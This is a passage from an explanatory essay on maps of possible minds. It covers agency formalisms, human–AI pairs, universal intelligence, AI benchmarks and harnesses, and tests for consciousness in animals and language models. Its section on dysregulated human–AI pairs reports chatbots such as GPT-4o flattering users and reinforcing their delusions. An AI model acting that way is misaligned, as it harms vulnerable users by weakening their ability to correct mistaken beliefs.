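| Systems with neurons, and machines | agency, interaction between individuals, computational complexity | ants, humans, robot swarms | between machines and organisms, along the agency axis |
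| Human–AI pairs | complexity of the AI, human feedback control, depth of exchange | a person with a robot vacuum cleaner, or with a language model | complex AI with rich conversation, until language models arrived |

The slime mould *Physarum* has no nerve cells, but it can find short routes between pieces of food. It spreads as a network of tubes, and tubes that carry more fluid become better at carrying it. Solé and colleagues describe its behaviour as if it were minimising the energy lost in transport,

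energy cost = ½ Σ (*L*/*D*)*Q*²,

where *L* is a tube's length, *D* is how easily it conducts fluid, *Q* is the flow through it, and Σ means adding up over all the tubes.

Suppose two tubes join the same two pieces of food, one twice as long as the other, and both start with *D* = 1. One unit of flow uses the least energy if two thirds of it goes through the short tube. That tube then widens and carries still more of the flow, until the mould has in effect chosen the short route, though no part of the mould compares the two. When an experimenter has laid out the channels, as in a maze, Solé and colleagues attribute the solution to the organism and the maze together, and call this hybrid cognition.

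The space that includes nervous systems also separates individuals from groups. An ant is a simple individual in a densely connected colony, while a honeybee learns and remembers more on its own. Experimenters have made hybrids here too, by adding robots that give off the right chemical cues to groups of insects. The insects treated the robots as members, and even a minority of robots could change the group's decisions.

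### Agency as a stake in survival

Most machines sit at the low end of the agency axis. Solé and colleagues define agency informally as a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with its surroundings so that it stays in existence as an organised whole. Their formal version starts with viability, *V*, which measures how far the system is from destruction. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The expected viability over a period of length *T* is

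*J*(π) = expected value of ∫₀ᵀ *V* d*t*,

and agency is how sensitive this total is to the policy:

agency = |∂*J*/∂π|.

A lizard on a freezing night takes shelter with probability *p*. If its total viability is 90 when it shelters and 20 when it doesn't, its expected viability is *J* = 20 + 70*p*, and its agency in this choice is 70. A chess program that survives equally well whatever move it makes has an agency of zero. Solé and colleagues point out that people can copy, pause or restart most machines without any loss to the machines, and that the machines' goals come from outside.

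The formula does not quite match the informal definition, which also requires some ability to choose well. The formula measures how much a system's choices matter to its survival. It therefore gives high agency to a moth near a candle, even one that flies straight into the flame, because the moth's survival depends heavily on where it flies.

Agency in this sense depends on a system's niche as well as its design. If the owner of the chess program decided to delete it after its next defeat, its agency would rise although its code had not changed. A patient kept alive by machines and nurses has little influence over her own survival, but her mind may be as active as ever. So the gap in agency between machines and organisms partly reflects how people treat machines, and is weak evidence that the two think differently.

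### People and AI systems as pairs

The third space maps pairs made up of a person and an AI system. People already rely on notebooks and calculators, but Solé and colleagues think that some people and AI systems are now so closely connected that studying either alone is misleading. They sort the pairs into three classes.

In an instrumental pair, the person makes the decisions and the AI is a tool, like a robot vacuum cleaner. In a cooperative pair, both partners are capable and work towards overlapping goals, as when a researcher uses a language model as a collaborator. In an integrated pair, perception and decision-making are spread across the person and the AI. Examples include possible future brain–computer interfaces and people whose thinking is tightly coupled to a language model.

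Integrated pairs can be regulated or dysregulated. In a regulated pair, the person can still monitor, interpret and correct what the AI does, and close contact makes the corrections faster. In a dysregulated pair, the person has stopped correcting the AI, though the contact is just as close. Solé and colleagues suggest this can happen when someone is isolated or emotionally unsettled, or grows too attached to a chatbot that always encourages them. They cite documented cases in which systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users or reinforced their delusions.

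An invented example shows why correction matters so much. Suppose a user has a mistaken belief, and each conversation with an agreeable chatbot strengthens it by 20%. If the user's own doubts then remove 30% of it, the belief is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84, each time, and only 3% is left after twenty conversations. If the chatbot is the same but the doubts remove only 10%, the multiplier is 1.08, and the belief is more than four times as strong after twenty conversations. The Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with two versions of one AI model likewise did better or worse depending on how they used it.

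Whether such a pair is one mind depends partly on how "mind" is defined. The pair can learn and make decisions as a unit, which is enough for the broad sense of the word, but there is no evidence that it has experiences of its own beyond the person's. The class is still useful because someone can enter such a pair without surgery, drugs or any clear moment of choice, and may not think of it as altering their mind.

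### How far the gaps depend on the drawing

Solé and colleagues chose their axes by hand, rather than measuring hundreds of traits and using a statistical method to find the dimensions that best separate the systems. Different axes could place the same systems closer together or farther apart. For instance, some machines would be much closer to animals if the agency axis measured how well a system pursues a goal in changing conditions instead of how much its survival depends on its choices.

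The positions are also only relative. Solé and colleagues state that their spaces are not metric, so a honeybee may be further along an axis than an ant, but nobody can say by how much. This makes gaps hard to interpret. Suppose four systems score 1, 2, 4 and 8. The gap between the last two looks large, but if one plots the number of doublings instead, the scores become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the systems are evenly spaced. The order is the same in both versions, and the maps are meant to show only order. Rescaling an axis in this way would not affect a claim such as "every known machine ranks below every known mammal on this axis", but it could undermine the claim that "the region between them is vast".

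The map of human–AI pairs is also described inconsistently. One axis is the degree of human feedback control in the text, but human cognitive complexity in the diagram's caption. This may be a slip, but the two are different, as Solé and colleagues make clear when they say that a dysregulated pair does not require a person of low ability. A brilliant but lonely engineer who believes everything a chatbot tells him would be at the high end of the caption's axis and the low end of the text's. Anyone using the map to find dangerous pairs would reach opposite conclusions about him depending on which description they used.

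### Impossible, unreachable or unvisited

Even a real gap can have several causes. Logic or physics rules out some minds. Others could exist but can't be reached from a given starting point, because every route passes through something that doesn't work. Evolving animals can't reach silicon chips for this reason. Still other minds may be missing only because no lineage has happened to evolve them and nobody has happened to build them.

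Solé and colleagues explain the gaps in their spaces in more than one way. They write that the gaps among systems without neurons are not impossible forms of cognition, and that many could be opportunities for engineers. When they discuss all three spaces, they attribute gaps to deep constraints and trade-offs. Each explanation could be true of different gaps, but they give no test for telling which one applies to a given gap.

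The most direct way to test whether a gap in the map reflects an impossibility is to try to build the missing system. For most of the history of computing, no machine could hold a rich and flexible conversation, and that part of the map's human–AI space was almost empty. Large language models then filled it within a few years, so an observer in 2010 who took the gap as a sign of impossibility would have been wrong. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the engineers may have used the wrong method.

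Palaeontologists have a better map of possible shells than anyone has of possible minds. In 1966 David Raup showed that a few numbers, such as how fast the tube widens as it coils, can generate the basic shape of most coiled shells. He could draw shells that no animal has ever grown, and others could ask whether such a shell would be too weak or too heavy. Real shells occupy only part of his space. The maps of minds have no such formula. A point with high agency and low computational complexity only describes a mind, and nobody can generate that mind from it to find out whether it would work.

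### Crows, octopuses and neural networks

If minds tend to converge on similar solutions from different starting points, an altered human mind might resemble minds that scientists already know, and prediction would be easier than Harari fears. If small differences in design lead to very different minds, his worry is stronger.

Birds provide the best evidence of convergence. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and birds have no layered cortex like the one mammals use for complex thought. Onur Güntürkün and Thomas Bugnyar nevertheless argue in *Cognition without Cortex* (2016) that crows and parrots match apes in several abilities, including waiting for a better reward and reasoning about what others can see. The two cases are not fully independent, because both groups inherited the basic parts of a vertebrate brain. Researchers also tend to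 give crows tasks first designed for apes or children, which can reveal abilities that crows share with us but not abilities that only crows have.

Octopuses are more distant relatives, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small, simple worm. They have since evolved eyes with a lens and retina much like ours, and they can learn and solve problems, which also suggests convergence. But their nervous system is very different, with most of its neurons in the arms. Octopuses are therefore evidence that minds can evolve similar abilities despite being organised differently. If an octopus's experience is also divided among its arms, this difference matters a great deal for understanding what it is like to have such a mind.

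Artificial neural networks seem to offer many more cases. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that networks with different designs, trained on different kinds of data, represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. They tested this by giving captions to language networks and the matching pictures to vision networks, then checking whether the two kinds of network treated the same items as similar. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would be perfect. If one compares each item's ten closest neighbours in a set of a thousand items, this score is far above chance, but it means that the networks share fewer than two of the ten.

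These networks are not independent cases either. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and vision models learn mostly from photographs that people chose to take. Their similarity may come from the structure of the world, as Huh's team believes, or from the human habits that shaped the data. Solé and colleagues add that ideas and phrases now pass from people to language models and back, which makes people and models less independent over time.

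The formula for related species shows roughly how little extra evidence many similar models provide. If every pair of models had a correlation of 0.9, a number invented for illustration, a hundred models would provide only about as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones. A network trained on a bat's echoes, or on other data that nobody chose for its interest to humans, would be a better test.

The evidence supports convergence on particular abilities that are useful in many environments, such as seeing, or remembering where food is. There is much less evidence that whole minds converge, and hardly any that experiences do. Someone adding a new sense to a human mind could therefore learn from animals what the sense might be good for, but would have little reason to expect it to feel the way it does to those animals.

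### Routes from a human mind

The most useful map for a person considering enhancement would show which other minds a human mind could become. None of the existing maps does this. Yampolskiy lists it among his open questions, asking whether a gradual process could change one mind into another without destroying it.

The order in which a mind is changed could matter as much as the intended result. Suppose that highly superior autobiographical memory is bearable only with unusual control over which memories come to mind. A person who gained the control first might be comfortable throughout, while a person who gained the memory first might be too exhausted to go on to develop the control. On a map with memory and control as its axes, both people would have the same starting point and the same intended endpoint.

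The problem grows quickly with more changes. Ten separate changes can occur in 3,628,800 different orders, passing through some of 1,024 possible combinations. Researchers would need to know which of those combinations are livable, but they can seldom yet predict the effects of even one change. Genetic engineers face a similar difficulty with single cells. Solé and colleagues note that these engineers try to design new genetic circuits that won't interfere with the cell's main functions, but that adding a gene regulator can still cause unexpected reactions or kill the cell, because evolved cells are not made of neatly separate parts.

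A livable combination of traits may also be unstable. Someone who becomes a little less cautious may accept further changes more readily. Someone else's altered mood might fade as the brain adjusts, so that they need stronger and stronger treatment to maintain it. A map would therefore have to show how each kind of mind tends to change over time, which researchers could learn only by following the same people for years after each alteration.

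## Comparing abilities and experience across unlike minds

Researchers need measurements that mean the same thing for each mind if they are to follow an altered mind for years or compare it with an octopus's. IQ scores won't work because they only compare a person with others of the same age. Some other measures of ability don't need a comparison group. Experience is much harder to measure because many minds can't report it and others might report it wrongly.

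### One score for any agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence for any system at all. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action given everything that has happened so far. The rule could describe a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. An agent that always guesses one head will win half the time if the coins are fair. A better agent would also keep count of the heads, in case the coins are biased.

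*V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−*K*(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count most. Σ means summing the weighted rewards over all environments a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

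Suppose there were only two environments, a game that rewards the agent for pressing a different button from last time, and chess. The complexities and rewards here are invented.

| | Button game (*K* = 3) | Chess (*K* = 8) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/256 | |
| Reward to a chess computer | 0 | 0.9 | 0.004 |
| Reward to a simple learner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.113 |

The learner records its recent moves and what followed them. It plays chess badly but scores about 32 times as high as the chess computer, which can only play chess. Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov.

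They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, and they point out that intelligence tests already reward a preference for simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth is 58. Both answers fit the data, so a test that marks 58 wrong is rewarding the choice of the simpler rule.

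*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting toward simpler environments is also hard to reconcile with Sloman's point that a design is good or bad only for a particular niche. A bee, for example, has to cope with meadows and gains nothing from doing well in simpler worlds without flowers.

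### Why nobody can calculate it

No program can compute *K* for every string of symbols. Suppose one could. With a few more lines, it could go through all possible strings in order and print the first one whose *K* is above a million bits. If the whole program were 10,000 bits long, it would be a 10,000-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits. That is a contradiction, so the program can't exist.

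Legg and Hutter accept this and present Υ as a definition rather than a test. Testers could approximate it by trying an agent in a large sample of environments and replacing *K* with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in the C-Test, a set of sequence puzzles. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the harder sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the next letter is g) has a complexity of 12. The test gave sensible results when people took it. Legg and Veness later worked on an approximation of Υ itself in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and they too note that a practical test is not straightforward to build.

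A worse difficulty is that *K* depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to write the descriptions. In most languages, the rules of chess take far more code than the button game. But someone could design a language with chess as a built-in command, so that chess takes 3 bits and the button game 8. The chess computer would then score 0.113 and the learner 0.016, reversing their ranking.

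Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine lengthens any description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Because *K* is an exponent in the formula, even a 10-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024.

AIXI is an idealised agent that gets the highest possible Υ. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that with a different choice of machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions) can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes an environment that helps explain this. It behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If the policy is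 to do nothing, and the machine's language makes such environments very short to describe, an idle agent can score very highly.

Nobody would choose such a language in good faith. Legg and Hutter found that the ranking of simple agents hardly changed between natural choices of language, and they expect the same for very capable machines. They admit that nobody has found an elegant way to pick the right one. The choice matters when comparing a person with a computer. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very well, because so much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

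The formula also leaves out experience. If a person and a machine acted identically in every environment, they would have the same Υ, even if the machine felt nothing. Legg and Hutter don't deny that consciousness and emotion exist, but they argue that these matter to their project only if they affect measurable performance. That is a reasonable position for engineers who want powerful machines, but it omits much of what someone deciding whether to alter her own mind would want to know.

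She would also learn little about trade-offs from a single number. An operation that made her far more persistent but somewhat less flexible could raise her Υ, and she could not tell from the total that she had lost anything.

### Rating the tasks

Hernández-Orallo has since worked on a method that doesn't reduce ability to a single number. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) rate how much each task demands of whoever attempts it, then find out which demands an AI system can meet. They call their collection of rated tasks ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

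*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the first version, which contains 16,108 written questions from 20 existing benchmarks. Each question is rated on 18 scales of cognitive and knowledge demands, for a total of 289,944 ratings. Ratings range from 0, for a negligible demand, to "5+", for anything above the highest level the scale describes.

The ratings are assigned to the questions, so they don't change when better systems appear. Saying that someone can usually handle reasoning tasks at level 5 would mean something even if no one else could, unlike saying that she has an IQ of 230.

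One common way to use such scales is to define a system's ability as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A simple curve then predicts its chance of success on other tasks:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(*a* − *d*))),

where *a* is the ability and *d* the demand. (The 2 is an invented figure for how sharply success falls off.) A system with an ability of 3 would succeed on 88% of tasks at level 2, half of those at level 3 and 12% of those at level 4. With many scales, the predictor has to consider them together, because a system that reasons well can still fail for lack of a single fact.

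An average score can't support predictions like these. Suppose two systems each answer half the questions on a benchmark correctly, but one fails whenever a question needs specialist knowledge and the other fails whenever it needs many steps of reasoning. On a new set of long logic puzzles, the first would do well and the second badly.

Zhou and colleagues report that the demand levels, together with a rating of how hard each question is to guess, can predict success well on individual questions outside the predictor's training data, including questions from new tasks and benchmarks. The result on new benchmarks is more impressive, because a predictor that had only fitted the quirks of familiar tests would fail there.

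Even so, the new benchmarks were also sets of written questions. The method deliberately uses capabilities that are meaningful to humans, which would make it hard to apply to an octopus or to a person with a magnetic sense. Raters can also score only the demands they have thought of. Psychologists who went to school might give the card-sorting task from Kunene a low rating because they never noticed that it requires familiarity with arbitrary rules.

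Some of what people fear losing, such as compassion, is largely a tendency to act in certain ways rather than an ability. A soldier may be able to recognise distress and still not act on it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* treats such tendencies as something to measure separately from abilities.

### Competence and performance

Every test of ability has to infer what a system can do (its competence) from what it does on a particular occasion (its performance). The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction famous in the 1960s. A tired speaker who muddles a sentence still knows the grammar of her language. A rat that ignores a maze may not know the way, or it may just not be hungry.

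A language model's test score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

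With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long histories so Astra could keep using earlier work. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested several settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
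|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. So most of its failures under the Standard harness came from having to work with only its own notes, even though it had invented a compact shorthand for them, and not from the difficulty of the puzzles.

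Which score measures Astra's competence depends on what one counts as part of its mind. ARC Prize argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and it uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. But human players remember their own reasoning between moves and don't have to rely on notes alone, so the adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people. ARC Prize's human baseline came from about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels.

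Adding more equipment would change what the test measures. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own programs, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human players had no such tools, and ARC Prize says those results describe the model and its tools together.

People draw wrong conclusions when they overlook test conditions. OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retained reasoning and condensed histories made a large difference to the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Astra appeared, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large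 improvement.

A success is usually better evidence about an ability than a failure. Astra could hardly have reached 99.9% on unfamiliar games by luck, whereas many things besides inability could explain a low score. Researchers can narrow down the explanations by changing the test conditions or examining how the failure happened. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of two earlier models to see where their reasoning went wrong. Someone testing an enhanced person would need to investigate her failures in the same way before concluding that she had lost an ability. She might still have it but need more time, or no longer care about the reward.

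High scores also have limits. ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra has general intelligence, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. Even a perfect score would not show whether playing them felt like anything.

### Extending a test of consciousness from people to octopuses

The philosopher Tim Bayne has said that the ideal test of consciousness would be like a thermometer that one could point at any substance (Templeton World Charity Foundation, *Can we measure consciousness with Dr. Tim Bayne*). Researchers are far from having such a test. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* that most proposed tests are of limited use, and that there is no test for many of the groups that most need one. They mention AI and neural organoids (clusters of brain cells grown in a laboratory) among the developments that make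 the need more urgent.

Bayne and colleagues regard validation as a fundamental challenge. Validating a test means showing that it detects what it is supposed to detect, and the natural way to do this is to start with cases everyone agrees on and work outwards. Researchers might look for a pattern of brain activity that is present in people who are awake and absent in people under deep anaesthesia. If it proved reliable, they could look for it in patients with brain injuries who can't speak or move, then in babies and monkeys, and eventually in octopuses or machines.

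Even the first stage relies on people's reports, which leave out any experience they have forgotten, but it is a reasonable start. The next few stages are also reasonable, because the injured brains they involve are still human.

The reasoning becomes circular for minds less like ours. To check that the test works in octopuses, researchers would need some octopuses they already knew were conscious and some they knew were not. If they could already tell which were which, they would have little need for the test. They could instead assume that the pattern means the same in an octopus as in a person, but that is what they were trying to check.

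Suppose a test for consciousness is positive for 95% of conscious people and 5% of unconscious ones. A researcher who thinks octopuses are equally likely to be conscious or not gets a positive result from one. If the test works as well in octopuses as in people, she should now be 95% confident that they are conscious. But if there is an even chance that the test is useless in octopuses, and comes out positive half the time whether or not they are conscious, she should be only about 73% confident. Testing more octopuses would show her whether the results were positive only half the time. But if the test responds to something that every octopus brain does, conscious or not, it will be positive in nearly all of them, and no sample will be large enough to reveal the mistake.

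A negative result would be just as ambiguous. It could mean that octopuses feel nothing, or that their brains produce experience in some other way.

The makers of early thermometers had a similar problem. They couldn't check that mercury expands evenly with temperature without already having a thermometer. They started from what feels hot or cold, then compared different instruments and used each to correct the others. Consciousness researchers could likewise look for several signs that appear and disappear together in people, and see whether the same signs go together in octopuses. If they did, that would be some evidence of a common cause, but the cause might be wakefulness or attention rather than experience. Physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained what their thermometers were measuring, but there is no comparable theory of consciousness.

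### Indicators from rival theories

Researchers can use several competing theories of consciousness without deciding between them, by listing the features that each theory associates with consciousness and checking which of them a system has. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its twenty authors include Bayne and several others who worked on the earlier paper.

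Different theories of consciousness lead researchers to look for different things. On global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when a central "workspace" of limited capacity makes it available to many specialised parts of the mind at once, such as those for speech, memory and planning. On higher-order theories, a conscious system must represent its own mental states. On recurrent processing theory, consciousness depends on signals feeding back from later stages of perception to earlier ones.

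Checking a machine for indicators drawn from theories of consciousness is better than judging a chatbot by its conversation, because a system trained on human writing can talk about feelings whether or not it has any. But the indicators alone don't give a probability that the machine is conscious, because that also depends on how much one trusts each theory. Suppose someone gives global workspace theory a 40% chance of being right and higher-order theories 30%, and thinks it 30% likely that only living brains can be conscious. They would give a machine with a workspace but no representation of its own states a 40% chance of being conscious. A colleague who agreed about which indicators the machine had, but trusted the workspace theory half as much, would say 20%.

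The indicators have the same circularity. Scientists developed the theories mainly by studying people who could report their experiences, so applying those theories to a machine again assumes that what matters in humans matters elsewhere.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, announced that they had found something like a workspace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) searched the activity inside language models for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how much each pattern of activity tends to affect what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts, as Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns it picks out the J-space.

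A model can use one of these patterns for many purposes. Once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, for instance, Claude can name the country's capital, currency or continent. According to *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a social-media post about the research, Claude could still hold a normal conversation when the researchers blocked its J-space, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Most of what the model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. Similarly, people can describe a plan they are making but not how they keep their balance.

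The blocking experiment is important because it suggests that the J-space contributes to the model's processing and does not merely accompany it. It is less surprising that the J-space's contents are reportable, since the researchers found it by searching for what the model was about to say. A more demanding test is whether the model also uses these contents for reasoning and other flexible tasks, because the search did not guarantee that it would.

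Anthropic was studying its own product, and it invited outside experts to comment. Dehaene and Naccache, who responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), are two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory of the brain. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and the team changed its report partly in response. This was serious scrutiny, though not the same as another laboratory repeating the experiments.

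Even if the finding holds up, it leaves open whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to "consciously accessible" brain activity, meaning activity that a person can describe, control and reason with. A system might have that kind of access and feel nothing. Someone who thinks a workspace is all there is to consciousness will take the finding as strong evidence that Claude has experiences, but someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body won't. The Jacobian lens also needs a system that produces words, so researchers can't use it to study the octopus.

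### Minds that represent themselves differently

Most evidence about experience ultimately rests on introspection, and a different mind might introspect differently. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, propose studying the possible forms of introspection, including those of animals, AI systems and enhanced humans. They define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way it can use to control what it is doing. For example, a person who notices a strong temptation to start an argument can leave the room.

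They suggest three ways in which such a process could vary. It may detect mental states directly or infer them from other evidence. Its results may be more like sensations or more like beliefs. And the system may or may not be able to change how the process works. To illustrate an unfamiliar combination, they imagine people who can't detect their emotions directly. Instead, an unconscious process monitors their behaviour and other people's reactions, and makes them see colours. A man who had started to shout would see the colour red, and so find out that he was angry.

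Minds could also classify their states differently. Kammerer and Frankish describe a creature called a controller that is aware of its mental states only as things it can do. When a human would remember the PIN of a bank card, the controller notices that it can withdraw money. When a human would feel terrified of a stranger, the controller notices that it can no longer talk back but can still run away. If we asked a controller whether it was afraid, it might say no, even though its state was much like a frightened person's.

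Other minds might notice things about themselves that we can't. A computer tracks how much memory it is using and when each file last changed. People don't know how much energy a thought takes, and they seldom know when they acquired a belief. Kammerer and Frankish think prostheses might one day let people introspect more than they can now.

Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection is so broad that it covers someone who works out that she is angry from the way she just slammed a door, which many philosophers would not call introspection. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, objects that the definition is too general to mark out a research programme. Kammerer and Frankish anticipate this objection, answering that a richer definition might build in human assumptions. *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs* supports them, arguing that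 research on humans alone could at best produce a theory of human introspection. Kammerer and Frankish also believe that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion produced by introspection, but readers who disagree can still use their map.

A change in what people report is hard to interpret because their experience may have changed, or the way they introspect it, or only the way they describe it. Kammerer and Frankish suggest giving people a task and looking for differences in their reports that don't match any difference in their performance. Fleming's *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) recommends methods that also allow for response bias, such as a general readiness to claim certainty.

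For example, suppose two people each judge 100 faint images and say whether they are sure.

| | "Sure" | Correct when sure | "Unsure" | Correct when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 60 | 57 | 40 | 18 |
| Tom | 60 | 45 | 40 | 30 |

Rosa and Tom each get 75 of 100 answers right, and each says "sure" 60 times. Rosa is right 95% of the time when she is sure and 45% when she isn't, while Tom is right 75% of the time either way. They see equally well and claim certainty equally often, but Rosa is better at telling when she has seen something.

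This kind of test doesn't require speech. Experimenters have let monkeys, dolphins and rats decline a bet when they are uncertain, though some researchers think the animals could do this without representing their own minds. *Introspection in LLMs* recommends similar tasks for language models, which have learned to talk about inner states from human writing and might do so even if they couldn't introspect. So far, such tests mostly measure confidence, and they would not show whether a mind classified its states as humans do or as a controller does.

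An enhancement could change introspection too, and the person might not realise it. After Sally Adee used the electric helmet, she said the voices of self-doubt had gone silent. The current may have stopped the doubt or only stopped her noticing it. We could test this by checking whether she still hesitated after a miss. If she did, some of the doubt was probably still there, and her report of silence would reflect a change in her introspection.

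## Who chooses the changes, and by what rules

If people can overlook part of a change to their own minds, it matters a great deal who chose the change and what they wanted. Harari expects armies, companies and governments to make these choices, and he thinks they would strengthen the traits they can use and let the others decay.

### What institutions pay for

Armed forces pay for narrow improvements. The US Air Force has let pilots take dextroamphetamine and modafinil on long missions. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme to stimulate nerves, hoping to help people learn foreign languages and other skills faster.

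But armies have paid some attention to the qualities that Harari expects them to neglect. In 2009 the US Army began asking soldiers to complete a questionnaire about their emotional, social, family and spiritual fitness. Civilian employers also want more than cleverness. The economist David Deming found in 2017 that the share of the American labour force in jobs requiring a lot of social interaction rose by nearly 12 percentage points between 1980 and 2012.

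However, institutions mostly want these qualities because they are useful. The army was trying to help soldiers withstand repeated deployments, and it would have less use for compassion so strong that they refused to fire. Harari seems wrong about which traits institutions value, but he may well be right that they would stop supporting a trait once it got in their way.

So far, parents have chosen among embryos, and their aims are usually broader. They can still end up selecting narrowly because companies can't score every trait. A couple who want a clever and kind child can get a weakly predictive score for cleverness and no useful score for kindness.

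### Goats, cows and guinea pigs

Harari's evidence that institutions might make minds worse comes from farming. In *Homo Deus*, he writes that the brightest goat in a herd causes the most trouble, so farmers bred animals with lesser mental abilities, and that the engineers of human minds might do the same to us. He has since compared people who supply data to technology companies with dairy cows, which he says give enormous amounts of milk but are less agile, curious and resourceful than their wild ancestors.

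Brain measurements seem to support him. Dairy cows' brains are on average 30.6% smaller than those of aurochs, the extinct wild cattle, according to The Cattle Range's *Domesticated cows have significantly smaller brains than bullfighting cattle* (2021). The brains of bullfighting cattle, which breeders select for aggression, have shrunk only about half as much. The underlying study covered 317 domestic cattle of 71 breeds, and brains were smallest in the breeds that people handle most and have selected most strongly for docility.

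Other species fit the pattern less well. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* found that pigs' brains were 18% smaller than those of wild boars, compared with 30–40% in some earlier claims. The Russian farm-fox experiment, in which breeders selected one strain for tameness and another for aggression, is a more direct test. In scans of 30 male brains, *Neuromorphological Changes following Selection for Tameness and Aggression* (2021) found that both strains had larger brains than ordinary farm foxes. *The cerebellar anatomy of red junglefowl and white leghorn chickens* notes that some domestic birds, such as homing pigeons, also have larger brain regions than their wild relatives.

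Dogs' brains are more than 24% smaller than wolves' for their body size. Garamszegi and Kolm (2024), in *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog*, tested whether that is unusual for the dog family. They used the relationship between brain size and body size in the dog's relatives to predict the brain sizes of 11 ancient breeds, and eight fell within the expected range. The clear exception in the family was the raccoon dog, a wild animal that hibernates and may not be able to feed a large brain through the winter. A small brain is therefore not necessarily a sign of domestication.

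The measurements also have problems. Modern wolves are the closest living relatives of dogs, not their ancestors. Farmers breed many animals to be heavier, which can make a brain look small for the body even if the brain has not shrunk. *Comparative cytoarchitectural and proteomic analysis of the primary motor cortex*, a study of pigs and wild boars, points out that brain mass is not a direct guide to how densely the neurons are packed.

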